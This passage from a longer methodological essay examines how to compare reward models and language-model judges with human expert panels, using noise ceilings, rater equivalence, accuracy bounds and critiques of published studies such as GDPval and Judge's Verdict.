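Blocs cause a more serious problem. Suppose again that the same quarter of the experts holds the minority view on all 30 contested pairs. The curve for the whole profession doesn't change, and the model is still worth 2.8 experts. But two members of the same bloc now agree on about 85% of pairs, while the model matches a member of the majority bloc on 82.7% and a member of the minority bloc on 58.7%. The model is therefore worth less than one expert to either bloc. Resnick and colleagues suggest calculating rater equivalence separately for groups that may judge differently, which requires enough labels from each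 group.

The same calculation can estimate how many experts a crowd panel is worth. The 2021 version proposes combining the votes of, say, ten amateurs, scoring the result against a held-out expert, and finding the point on the experts' curve with the same score. A developer with crowd labels on the test pairs could then check whether a crowd-trained model is worth as many experts as a crowd panel. If it is worth fewer, the crowd's votes contain information about expert preferences that the model has not captured.

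Shared mistakes make a large panel look better than it is. Suppose that on ten of the contested pairs, 75% of experts prefer the worse answer, perhaps because they all learned the same outdated rule. The held-out expert usually prefers it too, so the panel gets credit for the mistake.

| Experts on benchmark panel | Matches held-out expert on these pairs | Picks the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 25.0% |
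| 3 | 67.2% | 15.6% |
| 5 | 69.8% | 10.4% |

The power curve rises while the panel's judgment gets worse. A reward model that picked the better answer on all ten pairs would match the held-out expert on only 25% of them, so its correct choices would lower its rater equivalence. Outside evidence can reveal this problem, but adding experts who learned the same rule can't.

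## Deciding whether a model that beats individual experts is better

The invented reward model agrees with an expert more often than two experts agree with each other, and it is worth 2.8 experts. A model that knows no more than the experts, or even less, can get the same results if its judgments are more consistent than theirs, so these results don't show that the model judges answers better than a specialist does.

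### Steadier without knowing more

An expert's vote reflects both the view most of the profession shares and the expert's own mistakes and leanings. A reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so its judgments don't vary from day to day as an expert's can. If it learned from many raters, their individual leanings largely cancelled out in training. In the invented data, 80 pairs have a majority view, and an expert disagrees with it on ten of them while the model disagrees on five.

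Psychologists found this effect long before reward models existed. Paul Meehl's 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' forecasts with simple formulas, and the formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. Researchers had usually fitted the formulas to real outcomes, which gave the formulas information the clinicians lacked. In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Goldberg asked whether a formula could still outperform a clinician if it was fitted only to that clinician's judgments.

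Lewis Goldberg used ratings by 29 clinical psychologists, who had read the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients and rated each patient from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, he fitted an equation that predicted the psychologist's ratings from the 11 scores in a profile. He fitted the equations without using the patients' diagnoses. He then measured how well the psychologists and their equations matched the actual diagnoses, psychotic or neurotic.

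| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Equation copying a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Equation copying the average of all 29 | 0.33 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Equation fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

The equation beat the psychologist it copied because it was consistent. A typical equation's predictions correlated at 0.77 with the psychologist's own ratings. The part of the ratings that the equation captured contributed about 0.31 × 0.77 = 0.24 to the psychologist's accuracy, and the part it missed contributed the other 0.04. Replacing the psychologist with the equation gains 0.07 by removing the inconsistency and loses 0.04 of real insight. Copying the average of all 29 psychologists didn't help, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency.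 Equations that Goldberg built from a small set of cases also generally beat the psychologists on new patients.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* reports that even formulas with equal or intuitively chosen weights predict numerical outcomes better than clinical intuition. Because these weights aren't finely tuned, much of the formulas' advantage probably comes from applying the same rule to every case.

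The copied equation was still far less accurate than the one fitted to the diagnoses, and the best psychologist beat it too. A reward model that outscores single experts may likewise gain a little from consistency without adding new knowledge. The gain is easier to defend when the model averages out slips than when it averages out considered opinions, such as the psychiatrists' different clinical philosophies. A judgment isn't sounder just because it is closer to the middle of three philosophies than any one psychiatrist's judgment.

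### One score, many possible accuracies

Agreement with experts also can't show how often a model is right. Earlier we saw that a model scoring 90% against labels that are themselves 90% correct may be right on 80% or 100% of the items, depending on how many of the labels' errors it repeats. For choices between two answers, let S be the model's score against the labels, e the share of labels that are wrong, and w the share of all items on which the model repeats a wrong label. Then

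accuracy = S + e − 2w.

Each wrong label that a model repeats counts twice, because it raises the model's score by one item even though the model got that item wrong. The table applies this to 100 pairs with ten wrong labels.

| Wrong labels the model repeats | Its own errors on the other 90 pairs | Score against the labels | Pairs it gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 90 | 96 |
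| 5 | 5 | 90 | 90 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 80 |

Some statistical methods try to estimate a model's true accuracy from its score. Resnick and colleagues describe one, published by Lam and Stork in 2003, that assumes the model's errors are independent of the labels' errors. In this example, that assumption would imply an accuracy of 100%. Resnick and colleagues consider such assumptions unsafe because a model may rely on different features from people or process them differently, and nobody knows in advance how its errors will correlate with theirs.

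A crowd-trained reward model may share the experts' errors because it learned what appeals to ordinary people, and the same things can appeal to specialists. Suppose, for illustration, that confident wording sways both crowdworkers and specialists. Suppose also that each of the 80 pairs with a majority view in the invented data has a right answer, but that on ten of them (two clear and eight contested) most experts prefer the wrong answer because it sounds more confident. The vote shares stay the same, so they don't reveal the problem.

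The echoing model picks the confident wrong answer on all ten pairs and makes five mistakes elsewhere. The independent model picks the right answer on five of the ten and follows the majority everywhere else. Each model picks the minority answer on five pairs, two clear and three contested, so both score 76.7% against one expert and 82.5% against the majority of five. But the independent model is right on 75 of the 80 pairs, while the echoing model is right on 65, barely more than the average expert's 64.2.

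### Certifying a model without an answer key

Xu and colleagues tried to show, without knowing the right answers, that a model is more accurate than the average human annotator. Their method calculates an upper bound on the annotators' accuracy and a lower bound on the model's. If the model's lower bound is above the annotators' upper bound, the model must be more accurate than the average annotator, provided that two assumptions hold.

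The limit for the annotators follows from the fact that two people who are both right must agree. They may also agree on a wrong answer, so

P(two experts agree) ≥ P(both are right) ≥ P(one is right) × P(the other is right).

The last step assumes that one expert being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. This is plausible because some items are easier than others and experts tend to get the same ones right. Averaged over all the experts, the square of their average accuracy can't exceed their average agreement, which gives the earlier limit on average accuracy of √0.74 = 86.0% for the invented panel.

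This practical version of the limit can be slightly too low. If one of two experts is always right and the other is right half the time, they agree on 50% of pairs, and the formula gives 71% although their average accuracy is 75%. The strict version avoids this by including each expert's perfect agreement with herself in the average. For five experts who agree with one another 74% of the time on average, this raises average agreement to (5 × 1 + 20 × 0.74) / 25 = 0.792, and its square root is 89.0%. The two versions converge as the panel grows.

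The model's score against the panel's majority vote is the lower limit on its true accuracy. This relies on an assumption by Xu and colleagues that, where the majority is wrong, the model picks the right answer at least as often as any particular wrong one. On those items, the model is therefore right at least as often as it repeats the majority's error. On the remaining items, matching the majority means being right, so the score equals true accuracy.

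The invented model scores 82.5% against the majority of five, below both the practical limit of 86.0% and the strict limit of 89.0%, so the method can't show that it is better than an average expert. The model could still be better. If the majority view is always right, the model is right on 85.0% of pairs and an average expert on 80.0%, but neither limit is tight enough to detect this difference. Even the noise ceiling against the majority of five, 86.8%, is barely above the practical limit and below the strict one.

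For choices between two answers, the earlier upper limits on the noise ceiling also cap the experts' average accuracy, and they are tighter. The limit is 84.6% from agreement alone and 82.7% from the votes of a panel of five. The model falls 0.2 points short of the lower limit. It would qualify against the true ceiling of 80.0%, but an analyst with a real panel doesn't know that number.

### How sure the certificate is

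Both limits come from a sample of items, so the method also computes a confidence score. Let U be the annotators' limit, L the model's score and N the number of items. The analyst chooses two safety margins, t_u and t_l, that together use up the gap between the limits:

L − t_l = √(U² + t_u).

The confidence score is then

1 − exp(−2N t_u²) − exp(−2N t_l²).

Each exponential is an upper bound on the chance that sampling error exceeds one of the margins. The analyst can set t_u to half the gap or search for the split that gives the highest score.

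Xu and colleagues applied the method to published results on two datasets. In the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), people rate the sentiment of texts. In the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), they judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows the best of the models compared, with a confidence score calculated using the practical limit.

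| Test | Items | Practical limit | Strict limit | Best model | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, five classes | 2,210 | 66.0% | 79.0% | 59.1% | not certified |
| SST, two classes | 1,821 | 93.9% | 96.0% | 97.1% | 0.62 |
| SNLI, three classes | 10,000 | 87.9% | 90.4% | 91.9% | 0.9999 |

For the best SNLI model, setting t_u to half the gap gives 0.02 and leaves a t_l of about 0.029. With 10,000 items, the first exponential is e⁻⁸, or 0.0003, and the second is negligible. The two-class sentiment model leads by nearly as much, but its test is less than a fifth as large, so its confidence is only 0.62. BERT-large scored one point above the practical limit on the same test, but its confidence score was negative, so the formula gave no assurance.

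Reward-model tests are much smaller. With a panel of five, even the model that always found the majority view in the invented data would need about 70,000 pairs to reach a confidence of 0.95. A larger panel would help more than extra pairs, because its majority would be less noisy and the model's score against it would rise.

The certificate also covers only the average annotator, so the best annotator, or a panel of three, may still be more accurate than the certified model. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues more generally that serious flaws in popular language benchmarks affect comparisons between people and models.

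### The assumption that matters most

Xu and colleagues call their assumption about the model mild because even random guessing satisfies it, since a guesser picks the right label as often as any single wrong one. With five possible labels, a model can share some of the majority's errors and still meet the assumption, because its remaining choices can fall on other wrong labels. An answer pair has only one wrong answer, so the assumption requires the model to be right on at least half of the pairs where the panel's majority is wrong. A random guesser only just meets this condition, and a model with the same tastes as the experts may not.

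An example in their paper shows that a model's agreement with an annotator can be lower or higher than its accuracy. An annotator is right on 70% of items. A model is right on 80% of the items the annotator gets right and 60% of the items the annotator gets wrong. The model's accuracy is 74% and its agreement with the annotator is 68%, so agreement is a safe lower limit on accuracy. If we change the 60% to 40%, accuracy falls to 68% and agreement rises to 74%, so agreement overstates accuracy by six points.

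The echoing model fails in the same way. If it guesses right on half of the split pairs, it is right on 75.0% of all 100 pairs, which is below its supposed lower limit of 82.5%. It is right on only about a third of the pairs where a panel of five reaches the wrong majority. A larger panel would make its score more misleading, because the majority would prefer the confident wrong answers even more reliably.

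Xu and colleagues tested both assumptions on two tasks with known answers. Ten online workers looked at 100 generated images per task and named the most common color or shape. An annotator was right about the color 83.6% of the time, and 85.0% of the time when another annotator was right. For shapes, the figures were 54.2% and 58.6%. Where the annotators' combined label was wrong, both models got every color right. On shapes, the weaker model was right on 11 of 19 such images (57.9%) and the stronger one on 17 (89.5%). These shape percentages are rough estimates because the sample is so small.

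The test is also an easy one for this assumption, because the models detected and counted objects in generated images and had no obvious way to pick up the annotators' habits. A reward model learns directly from human preferences. Models also learn from people's labels in the sentiment and inference tests, but nobody could check the assumption there because no independent answers exist. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true labels wherever possible, and they note that their assumptions may fail if annotators collude. The assumptions can also fail without collusion if the model and the experts share a taste.

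### Two readings of unusually high agreement

Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) faced the same question in *Judge's Verdict*, a study of 54 language models used as judges. The models and three trained annotators each compared 1,994 generated answers with reference answers and scored every answer 0, 0.5 or 1. The average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.801.

The researchers dropped the models whose scores correlated with the annotators' average at less than 0.80, which left 36. They then computed a z-score for each model by subtracting the annotators' average kappa with one another from the model's average kappa with the annotators, and dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the annotators' kappas. They called the 23 models with a z-score between −1 and 1 "human-like" and the four with a z-score above 1 "super-consistent".

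Han and colleagues offer two explanations for the super-consistent models. The models may find the correct score more reliably than a single annotator because they filter out human errors, or they may follow the majority's simpler view and miss subtleties that lead careful people to disagree. The researchers say their benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations. They suggest testing the models on artificial data with unambiguous answers, and asking domain experts whether the models match expert consensus or lose valid minority views.

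The four models' advantage is also very small. Their kappas ranged from 0.804 to 0.813, only 0.003 to 0.012 above the annotators' average. GPT-4.5 had a higher kappa (0.806) than one of the four, but it counted as human-like because its z-score of 0.90 was below the cutoff of 1. The standard deviation is calculated from only three annotators' kappas, and raising the cutoff to 1.5 would leave no super-consistent models.

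Han and colleagues suggest human-like models for work in which the range of human judgment matters, such as content moderation, and super-consistent models for standardized tests. But a model can reach a human-like level of agreement without preserving the range of human views. In the invented data, a model that chose the minority answer on seven clear pairs and the majority answer on all the others would agree with an expert on about 74% of pairs, as another expert would. It would look human-like because of seven choices that 95% of experts would reject, and it would not represent the views of any minority.

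### Looking beyond the votes

The most direct check is to find out who was right. Resnick and colleagues note that true answers are often available for at least part of a test set, even if they are expensive or arrive late. Biopsies, surgery and long-term follow-up show whether a reading of a scan was correct, and later events show whether a forecast was. An analyst testing a medical reward model can look up doses and guidelines, and can also pick pairs in which the two answers predict different outcomes for a real patient.

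These labels allow a direct test of the key assumption because they identify the pairs on which the majority was wrong, though there may not be many. With 20 such pairs, the share that the model gets right has a standard error of about 11 points. That is precise enough to detect a model that repeats nearly all of the majority's errors, but not one that repeats 60% of them. The checkable pairs may also be unrepresentative. For example, a model that chooses the right dose may still be a poor judge of how to break bad news.

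Without true answers, an analyst can still look for contradictions. Fluri and colleagues (2023) did this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, for decisions that people can't easily verify. They found a chess engine that gave opposite evaluations to equivalent positions, and GPT-4 forecasts of sports records that moved back and forth over time, though a record can only improve. An analyst can test the effect of confident wording in the same way, by rewriting one answer in a pair to sound more or less certain, keeping its claims the same, and scoring the pair again. If the preference flips, tone affected at least one of the model's two choices. The analyst should also show the rewritten pairs to a few experts, because the main concern is a weakness that the model and the experts share. Some flips will be legitimate, since an answer ought to sound uncertain when the evidence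 is weak.

### Reviewing the disputed pairs

The model and the majority of five differ on 17.5 of the 100 invented pairs on average. Where they agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so only the disputed pairs can show which is more accurate. New experts can review these pairs with more time and access to reference works. They shouldn't know which answer the model chose or how the panel voted. Mixing in some undisputed pairs makes it harder for them to guess why they are seeing a pair.

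With 17 disputed pairs, one side would have to win 13 for chance to be an unlikely explanation (two-sided p = 0.049). In the invented data, a single new expert would on average side with the panel on 9.6 disputed pairs and with the model on 7.9, which is consistent with a model worth fewer than five experts. Counting all 17.5 as the model's errors would overstate its errors, because ten of them are split pairs, on which reviewers will also divide evenly.

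Reviewers from the same profession may share the panel's blind spots. Asking them to verify specific claims instead of choosing again reduces this risk.

Breaking the score down by how much the panel agrees helps show where the model's advantage comes from. The last column of the table gives a sixth expert's score on the same pairs.

| Vote of the five experts | Expected pairs | Model's score | Sixth expert's score |
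|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 47 | 93.8% | 90.7% |
| 4 to 1 | 29 | 82.2% | 75.9% |
| 3 to 2 | 24 | 60.7% | 57.3% |

The model's lead is largest on the four-to-one votes. Most experts hold the same view on these pairs but individuals often depart from it, so a consistent model has the most to gain. If a model led on divided votes but trailed the sixth expert on unanimous ones, it would probably be missing something that specialists find obvious. The invented model contradicts a unanimous panel on about three pairs, which a developer can read in a few minutes. About half of these are its mistakes on clear pairs.

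The disputed pairs and the breakdown by consensus cannot reveal errors that the model and the majority share, but the minority's reasons may reveal some of them. On about 38 of the invented pairs, the model sides with the majority while one or two experts dissent. If those experts wrote down why, a reviewer can assess those reasons without seeing the vote. For example, a dissenter might write that the preferred answer ignores a drug interaction, which the reviewer can check. If the objection holds up, the majority and the model were both wrong, and the model's error was scored as correct.

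The number of these losses to a reasoned minority is a rough minimum for w in the accuracy formula. The true value could be higher, because dissenters may not explain themselves and the 47 unanimous pairs have no dissenters.

### When there is no right answer

If two answers differ only in tone, or reflect two respectable clinical philosophies, a model can't be more accurate than an expert, though it can still be better in other ways.

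One way a model that beats individual experts can be better is that its choices satisfy more people. If the model replaces a randomly chosen expert, another expert will agree with the choice on 76.7% of pairs instead of 74.0%. Resnick and colleagues base this measure on Jeremy Bentham's utilitarian principle that everyone's satisfaction counts equally. The measure is meaningful only if the panel represents the people whose satisfaction matters. It also gives a mild preference the same weight as a serious objection, so an analyst who recorded the strength of preferences should check whether the model loses mostly on strong ones.

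A model that beats individual experts may be closer to what experts would choose on reflection. To test this, the analyst can ask experts to choose again on pairs where they differed from the model and on pairs where they agreed with it, without revealing whose choice was whose. If experts often switch to the model's answer, and rarely abandon choices they shared with it, the model is correcting mistakes by their own standards. If they repeat their first choice and can defend it, the model's preferences differ from theirs.

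A higher average can hide a loss for some experts. Suppose again that the same quarter of the experts hold the minority view on all 30 contested pairs. The table shows how often a member of each bloc would agree with a randomly chosen expert and with the model.

| Member of | Agreement with a random expert | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Majority bloc | 77.8% | 82.7% |
| Minority bloc | 62.8% | 58.7% |
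| Whole profession | 74.0% | 76.7% |

Replacing a random expert with the model helps three quarters of the profession by about five points and hurts the rest by about four. A random expert sometimes belongs to the minority bloc and shares its preferences, while the model matches the bloc's choice on only three of the 30 contested pairs. If patients or clients also differ in which philosophy suits them, the minority among them would suffer the same loss. The hospital would then have to decide whether the average gain justifies that loss, or keep having people decide the contested pairs.

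## Checking published comparisons of models with experts

A published comparison usually gives one figure for how well a model agrees with experts and another for how well the experts agree with each other. Whether a reader can set the two side by side depends on choices that often appear only in the methods section. Six questions bring them out:

1. Who were the experts, how many judged each item, and who ran the study?
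2. What was the reference: one expert, a majority vote, an average rating or a label settled by discussion?
3. Did the researchers score the model and the experts against the same reference, on the same items?
4. What did they do with ties and with items on which the experts disagreed?
5. If they give a human ceiling, how did they find it, and from whose judgments?
6. How wide are the intervals, and do they count items or single votes?

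Most of the studies below tested language models as judges that grade answers or choose between them. The questions apply to these judges as well as to reward models, because researchers compare a judge's choices with the experts' in the same way.

### GPT-4 against dietitians and psychologists

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare answers in their own fields for *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. Each group saw 25 questions, each with one answer from GPT-4o and one from GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4 judged the same pairs, both with and without being told to act as an expert, and ten lay users per field judged them later.

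| Who agreed on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 acting as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and lay users | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 acting as an expert, and lay users | 76% | 76% |

The abstract gives only the 68% and 64%, so a later paper may cite either pair of figures.

GPT-4 was probably scored against one combined label per question, such as the majority vote, while the experts were scored against one another. All eight of GPT-4's figures are multiples of four points, which is the step size for 25 questions with one label each. An average over 250 separate votes would rarely produce that pattern. By the formulas for the noise ceiling, an expert who agrees with a colleague on 75% of pairs would match the majority of the others on 75% to 85% of questions. If GPT-4 was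 scored against the majority, it trailed a dietitian by at least the published 11 points, and perhaps by as many as 21.

The sample is too small to show how large the gap is, or whether there is one. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians on 16 of 25 questions, with a 95% interval of about 45% to 80%, which includes the experts' own 75%. The sample is also too small to establish that GPT-4 agrees more with lay users than with experts. It agreed with the lay users on 20 questions in each field, and with the experts on 16 in dietetics and 15 in mental health. Szymanski and colleagues report p < 0.0001 for this difference, but votes on the same question aren't independent. A rough test that counts each question once gives p-values of about 0.2 in dietetics and 0.1 in mental health.

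The experts' written reasons are more informative than the percentages. The experts objected to harmful or outdated advice that GPT-4 overlooked. GPT-4 also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts preferred short, plain answers, and some psychologists worried that too much information would overwhelm a client. When GPT-4 acted as a psychologist, its agreement with real psychologists on which answer was clearer fell from 70% to 40%, though each figure comes from only about ten questions.

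Both the judge and the models that wrote the answers are now several generations old. Jha later found the same lean toward lay preferences in three language models on MultiPref. The shortfall against experts has not held up as a general rule, and depends on the field and the model. The psychotherapy judge described in the first section and some models on the law exams in LEXam did better than individual human experts, but every system that Zhu and colleagues tested in graphic design did poorly.

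### Five points below the experts

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional work, includes a grader that closely resembles a reward model. For 220 tasks, people from the relevant occupation compared pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them, spending more than an hour on each comparison on average. OpenAI then trained a model to make the same choices. Its choices matched the experts' 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

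The grader's 66% and the experts' 71% both measure agreement with single experts, so they can be compared directly. If no comparison ended in a tie, random guessing would score 50%, so the grader beat chance by 16 points and the experts beat it by 21. Expert agreement of 71% is compatible with a ceiling anywhere from 71% to 82%, so the grader could be anywhere from 5 to 16 points below the best possible model. The claim that the grader came within five points of a human expert holds, subject to sampling error, but it doesn't show that little room for improvement remains. OpenAI calls the grader experimental and based its headline results on human graders instead.

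*MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, uses the same measure of agreement for pass-or-fail criteria. Its automated rater agreed with human experts on 96.2% of judgments (95% interval 94.7% to 97.6%), and the experts agreed with each other on 99.8% (99.6% to 100%). The paper describes this as matching 96.4% of human agreement, which is 96.2 divided by 99.8.

Such a ratio makes any rater look better because it includes agreement by chance. A rater who passed criteria at random, at about the usual rate, would agree with an expert 57.6% of the time, which is 58% of human agreement. On the *GDPval* figures, a coin toss would reach 70%. Disagreement rates show the difference more clearly. The automated rater disagreed with an expert on 3.8% of judgments, 19 times the 0.2% rate for a second expert. The intervals are far apart, so the automated rater is less reliable than a human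 one on this material, though its kappa of 0.911 is high.

The researchers filtered the criteria to focus on factual, quantitative and structural requirements, and all three human raters gave the same verdict on 99.7% of them. The physicians who judged the HealthBench cases disagreed far more often. The 96.2% is good evidence that a model can check whether a spreadsheet contains a required total, but it doesn't show how well the model would do on criteria that require specialist judgment.

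Another problem is that agreement between human graders can be a low standard. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), human graders wrote their own marking schemes and independently scored answers to business cases, and an automated grader scored the same answers. The automated and human scores were within ten percentage points of each other 40% of the time, compared with 46.7% for two human scores. That comparison is fair, and it supports the researchers' statement that the two levels of agreement are close. But more than half of the pairs of human scores differed by more than ten points.

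When the graders reviewed the automated grading afterwards, they called 96% of it acceptable or mainly acceptable. The 40% figure is for the same automated grader, and only that figure measures independent agreement. An expert can accept a grade that she would not have given herself, and seeing it first may pull her toward it. The researchers claim only that the automated scores tend to rise with the human ones, with a rank correlation of 0.54, and their evidence supports that claim.

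### One expert against an average of experts

The widest published gap between a model and its experts comes from a study of management advice. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026), 16 practicing managers rated a language model's recommendations in ten business scenarios. They scored each recommendation from 1 to 5 on four qualities, such as how well it respected the stated constraints. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same recommendations.

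The judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.715 with the managers' average. Across the 120 possible pairs of managers, the mean correlation was 0.158. The researchers concluded that the judge tracks the panel's overall opinion more consistently than any single expert tracks another. Some pairs of managers had correlations as high as 0.88, so "any" is too strong even if the figures are taken at face value.

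The larger problem is that 0.715 and 0.158 measure different things. Averaging 16 managers removes most of their individual biases and errors, so anyone who partly shares the group's common view will correlate better with the average than with a single manager.

A simple model shows how much better. Suppose the experts are interchangeable and two of them correlate at r. A further expert should then correlate with the average of k others at about

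r / √(r + (1 − r)/k).

For the managers, r is 0.158 and k is 16, which gives 0.34. That figure, more than twice the published 0.158, is the one to compare with the judge's 0.715. The same model gives a ceiling, because even a judge who knew the shared view exactly could correlate with the average at only

√(r / (r + (1 − r)/k)),

which is 0.87 here.

Two other 2026 studies made similar comparisons with much smaller panels. *MedSkillAudit* (Hou, Lao and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated reviewer of "skills", packages of instructions that AI agents use for medical research. Two experts scored 75 skills from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the automated score with the experts' average. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (Dorm and Vesterbacka, 2026) compared a language-model judge with three experts, leaving out one expert at a time and averaging the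 other two. Both studies used the intraclass correlation, which, unlike an ordinary correlation, also falls when one rater scores consistently higher than another. The estimates in the last two columns are rough because they treat it as an ordinary correlation.

| Study | Model with panel average | Two experts with each other | Expert with panel average (estimate) | Best possible model (estimate) |
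|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozturk Birim and colleagues | 0.715 | 0.158 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Hou and colleagues | 0.449 | 0.300 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Dorm and Vesterbacka | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

The model still leads in all three rows, but by much less than in the published figures. The lead falls from 0.56 to 0.37 among the managers and by about half in the other two studies.

### How much of each lead remains

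The judge of management advice keeps a clear lead over a single manager on these ten scenarios. By the same model, the average of 11 or 12 managers would predict another manager's ratings as well as the judge does, but that number is very uncertain. If all 40 ratings were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation would run from about 0.52 to 0.84, equivalent to averaging anywhere from 3 managers to more than 80. The ratings aren't independent, because they come from only ten recommendations. With a sample size of ten, the interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.93, which includes the 0.34 expected of a single manager.

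A correlation also doesn't show whether two raters score at the same level. The judge's average rating was 3.53 and the managers' was 4.58. The judge came within one point of the managers' average 57.5% of the time, which the researchers call acceptable agreement. A judge that gave every recommendation a 4 would come within one point of any average between 3 and 5, which probably includes all of the managers' averages here. So the evidence supports using this judge to pick the better of two recommendations, which is mostly what the researchers went on to do, but not treating its scores as equivalent to a manager's.

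The reviewer of medical skills fares worse. Hou and colleagues report that it agreed with the experts more (0.449) than the first two experts agreed with each other (0.300), but the 95% interval for its agreement runs from 0.250 to 0.610, which includes both 0.300 and the 0.37 expected of a third expert. The order was reversed for the four release decisions, which ranged from "production ready" to "reject": weighted kappa was 0.215 between the system and the experts' combined decision and 0.270 between the experts.

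"Expert 1" was two people, one of whom rated 45 skills and the other 30. The experts had no calibration session before rating, which the researchers give as a reason for the low agreement. The overall figure hides a reversal in academic writing, where the system's scores ran opposite to the experts' (intraclass correlation −0.567). The researchers trace this to their own scoring rules, which penalized regular paragraph structure and standard scientific hedging as signs of machine writing, while the experts considered them good style. The category has only 15 skills, so the size of the reversal is uncertain. The study supports using the system as a first filter for broken or unsafe skills, but it doesn't support the claim that the system agrees with experts better than they agree with each other.

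### A company checks its own judge

Dorm and Vesterbacka work for Redpine, a Swedish company whose product, Redpine Science, lets AI agents search the scientific literature. They measured whether an agent answers medical questions better with the product than with web search alone. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each answer stated, contradicted or left out each fact that a good answer should contain.

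To check the judge, three experts with PhDs labeled a sample of the answers without knowing which search tool had produced them. The main sample contained 154 facts from answers to 22 questions. The average kappa was 0.59 between the judge and an expert, and 0.48 between two experts. Both figures measure agreement with a single expert on the same facts, so this comparison is fairer than the intraclass correlations in the table. The judge's lead of 0.11 is also much larger than any in Han and colleagues' study, but Dorm and Vesterbacka give no interval for it, and 22 questions is a small sample.

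Dorm and Vesterbacka attribute the judge's lead partly to the experts' disagreement and call the result "alignment with a noisy panel, not superiority to it". They had decided before the experts began to call the judge adequate only if agreement among the experts reached an alpha of 0.80 on whether a fact was stated and 0.667 on the three-way label. Agreement reached 0.53 and 0.49, so the researchers drew no verdict. They also ran the Alternative Annotator Test with an allowance of 0.2. The judge beat all three experts, but the researchers declined to treat that as proof because the test gets easier when a panel disagrees more.

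That restraint deserves credit in a company's report on its own product, but some choices still favor the judge. It matched the experts' majority on 90% of the facts, excluding ten of the 154 on which the experts had no majority. The three experts had earlier reviewed the answer keys, and the judge came from the same model family as the Claude model that wrote them. A second judge from a different developer did nearly as well, with a kappa of 0.55 and an 85% match with the majority, so the shared model family is a less likely explanation for the first judge's results.

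The experts' agreement also varied by field, from an alpha of 0.75 on sepsis to 0.20 on immunology, where the sample had only 16 facts. Each expert had reviewed the keys in their own field, but all three labeled every question in the main sample. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from experts labeling questions outside their specialty. If so, a panel of specialists in each field would set a higher standard for the judge.

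The check matters because Redpine's main result rests on this judge. According to the judge, answers stated 80.1% of the required facts with Redpine Science and 70.2% with web search alone. Dorm and Vesterbacka combined the judge's verdicts with the experts' labels and estimated a gain of 15.5 points across all 179 questions, with a 95% interval from −1.9 to 33.0. The experts' labels are compatible with the judge's ten-point gain, but there are too few of them to confirm it or to rule out no gain. The evidence that the judge agrees with an expert about as well as another expert does is stronger than the evidence from experts' labels that the product improves answers.

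### A human figure from other judges

The study of research ideas by Bao and colleagues, discussed in the first section, compared reward models with a human figure that came from different people judging different material. Each of the 6,749 scientists in the study rated five ideas based on a single preprint, on a scale from 1 to 9, and the researchers paired only ideas rated by the same scientist.

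Every pair therefore has exactly one expert. This makes the reference clear, but nobody can compute agreement between experts on these pairs or directly estimate a ceiling. The expert also has a personal stake in the ideas. The scientists rated ideas that resembled their own as more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel. Another specialist in the same field without that stake might well have chosen differently.

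To get a human figure, Bao and colleagues used 26,731 conference submissions with public reviews. They compared pairs of submissions to the same conference using the scores from, for example, each one's first reviewer, then checked whether the second reviewers' scores favored the same submission. The two comparisons agreed 61.0% of the time. The first reviewers of two submissions are usually different people, and one may be a harsher marker. This adds noise that is absent when one scientist ranks five ideas alone, so Bao and colleagues treat the 61.0% as a floor.

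The 61% agreement on conference papers can't serve as a strict floor or ceiling for the scientists' pairs. Even if scientists had agreed on 61% of their pairs, the ceiling could lie anywhere from 61% to 73%, and conference papers may be easier or harder to tell apart than five ideas drawn from one preprint. The test pairs were also filtered differently from the conference pairs. Bao and colleagues dropped ties, which removes hard cases. They also dropped any pair whose order followed from two others, so the remaining pairs are mostly neighbors in a scientist's ranking, which are the hardest to separate. Dropping ties makes the test easier and dropping implied pairs makes it harder, so the net effect is unknown.

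The claim that the trained models exceed the human figure is therefore weak, and the results by field weaken it further. On feasibility, the models trained for biology and for social science each reached 62%, one point above the human figure of 61.0%. If the fields supplied test pairs in proportion to their preprints, social science had about 450, which gives a standard error of more than two points. The models trained for fields with fewer ratings didn't consistently exceed the human figure. The chemistry model scored 60% on novelty and 48% on feasibility, and the medicine model scored 60% on feasibility.

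The finding about public reward models is much stronger because it doesn't depend on the human figure. The three leading models that Bao and colleagues tested scored between 47% and 55% on feasibility, probability of being true and novelty. Noise in the scientists' ratings could explain these scores only if no model could do much better, but models trained on those ratings scored between 62% and 69% on held-out pairs in biology and social science. Apart from luck, a model can't score above the ceiling, so these higher scores set a lower limit on it.

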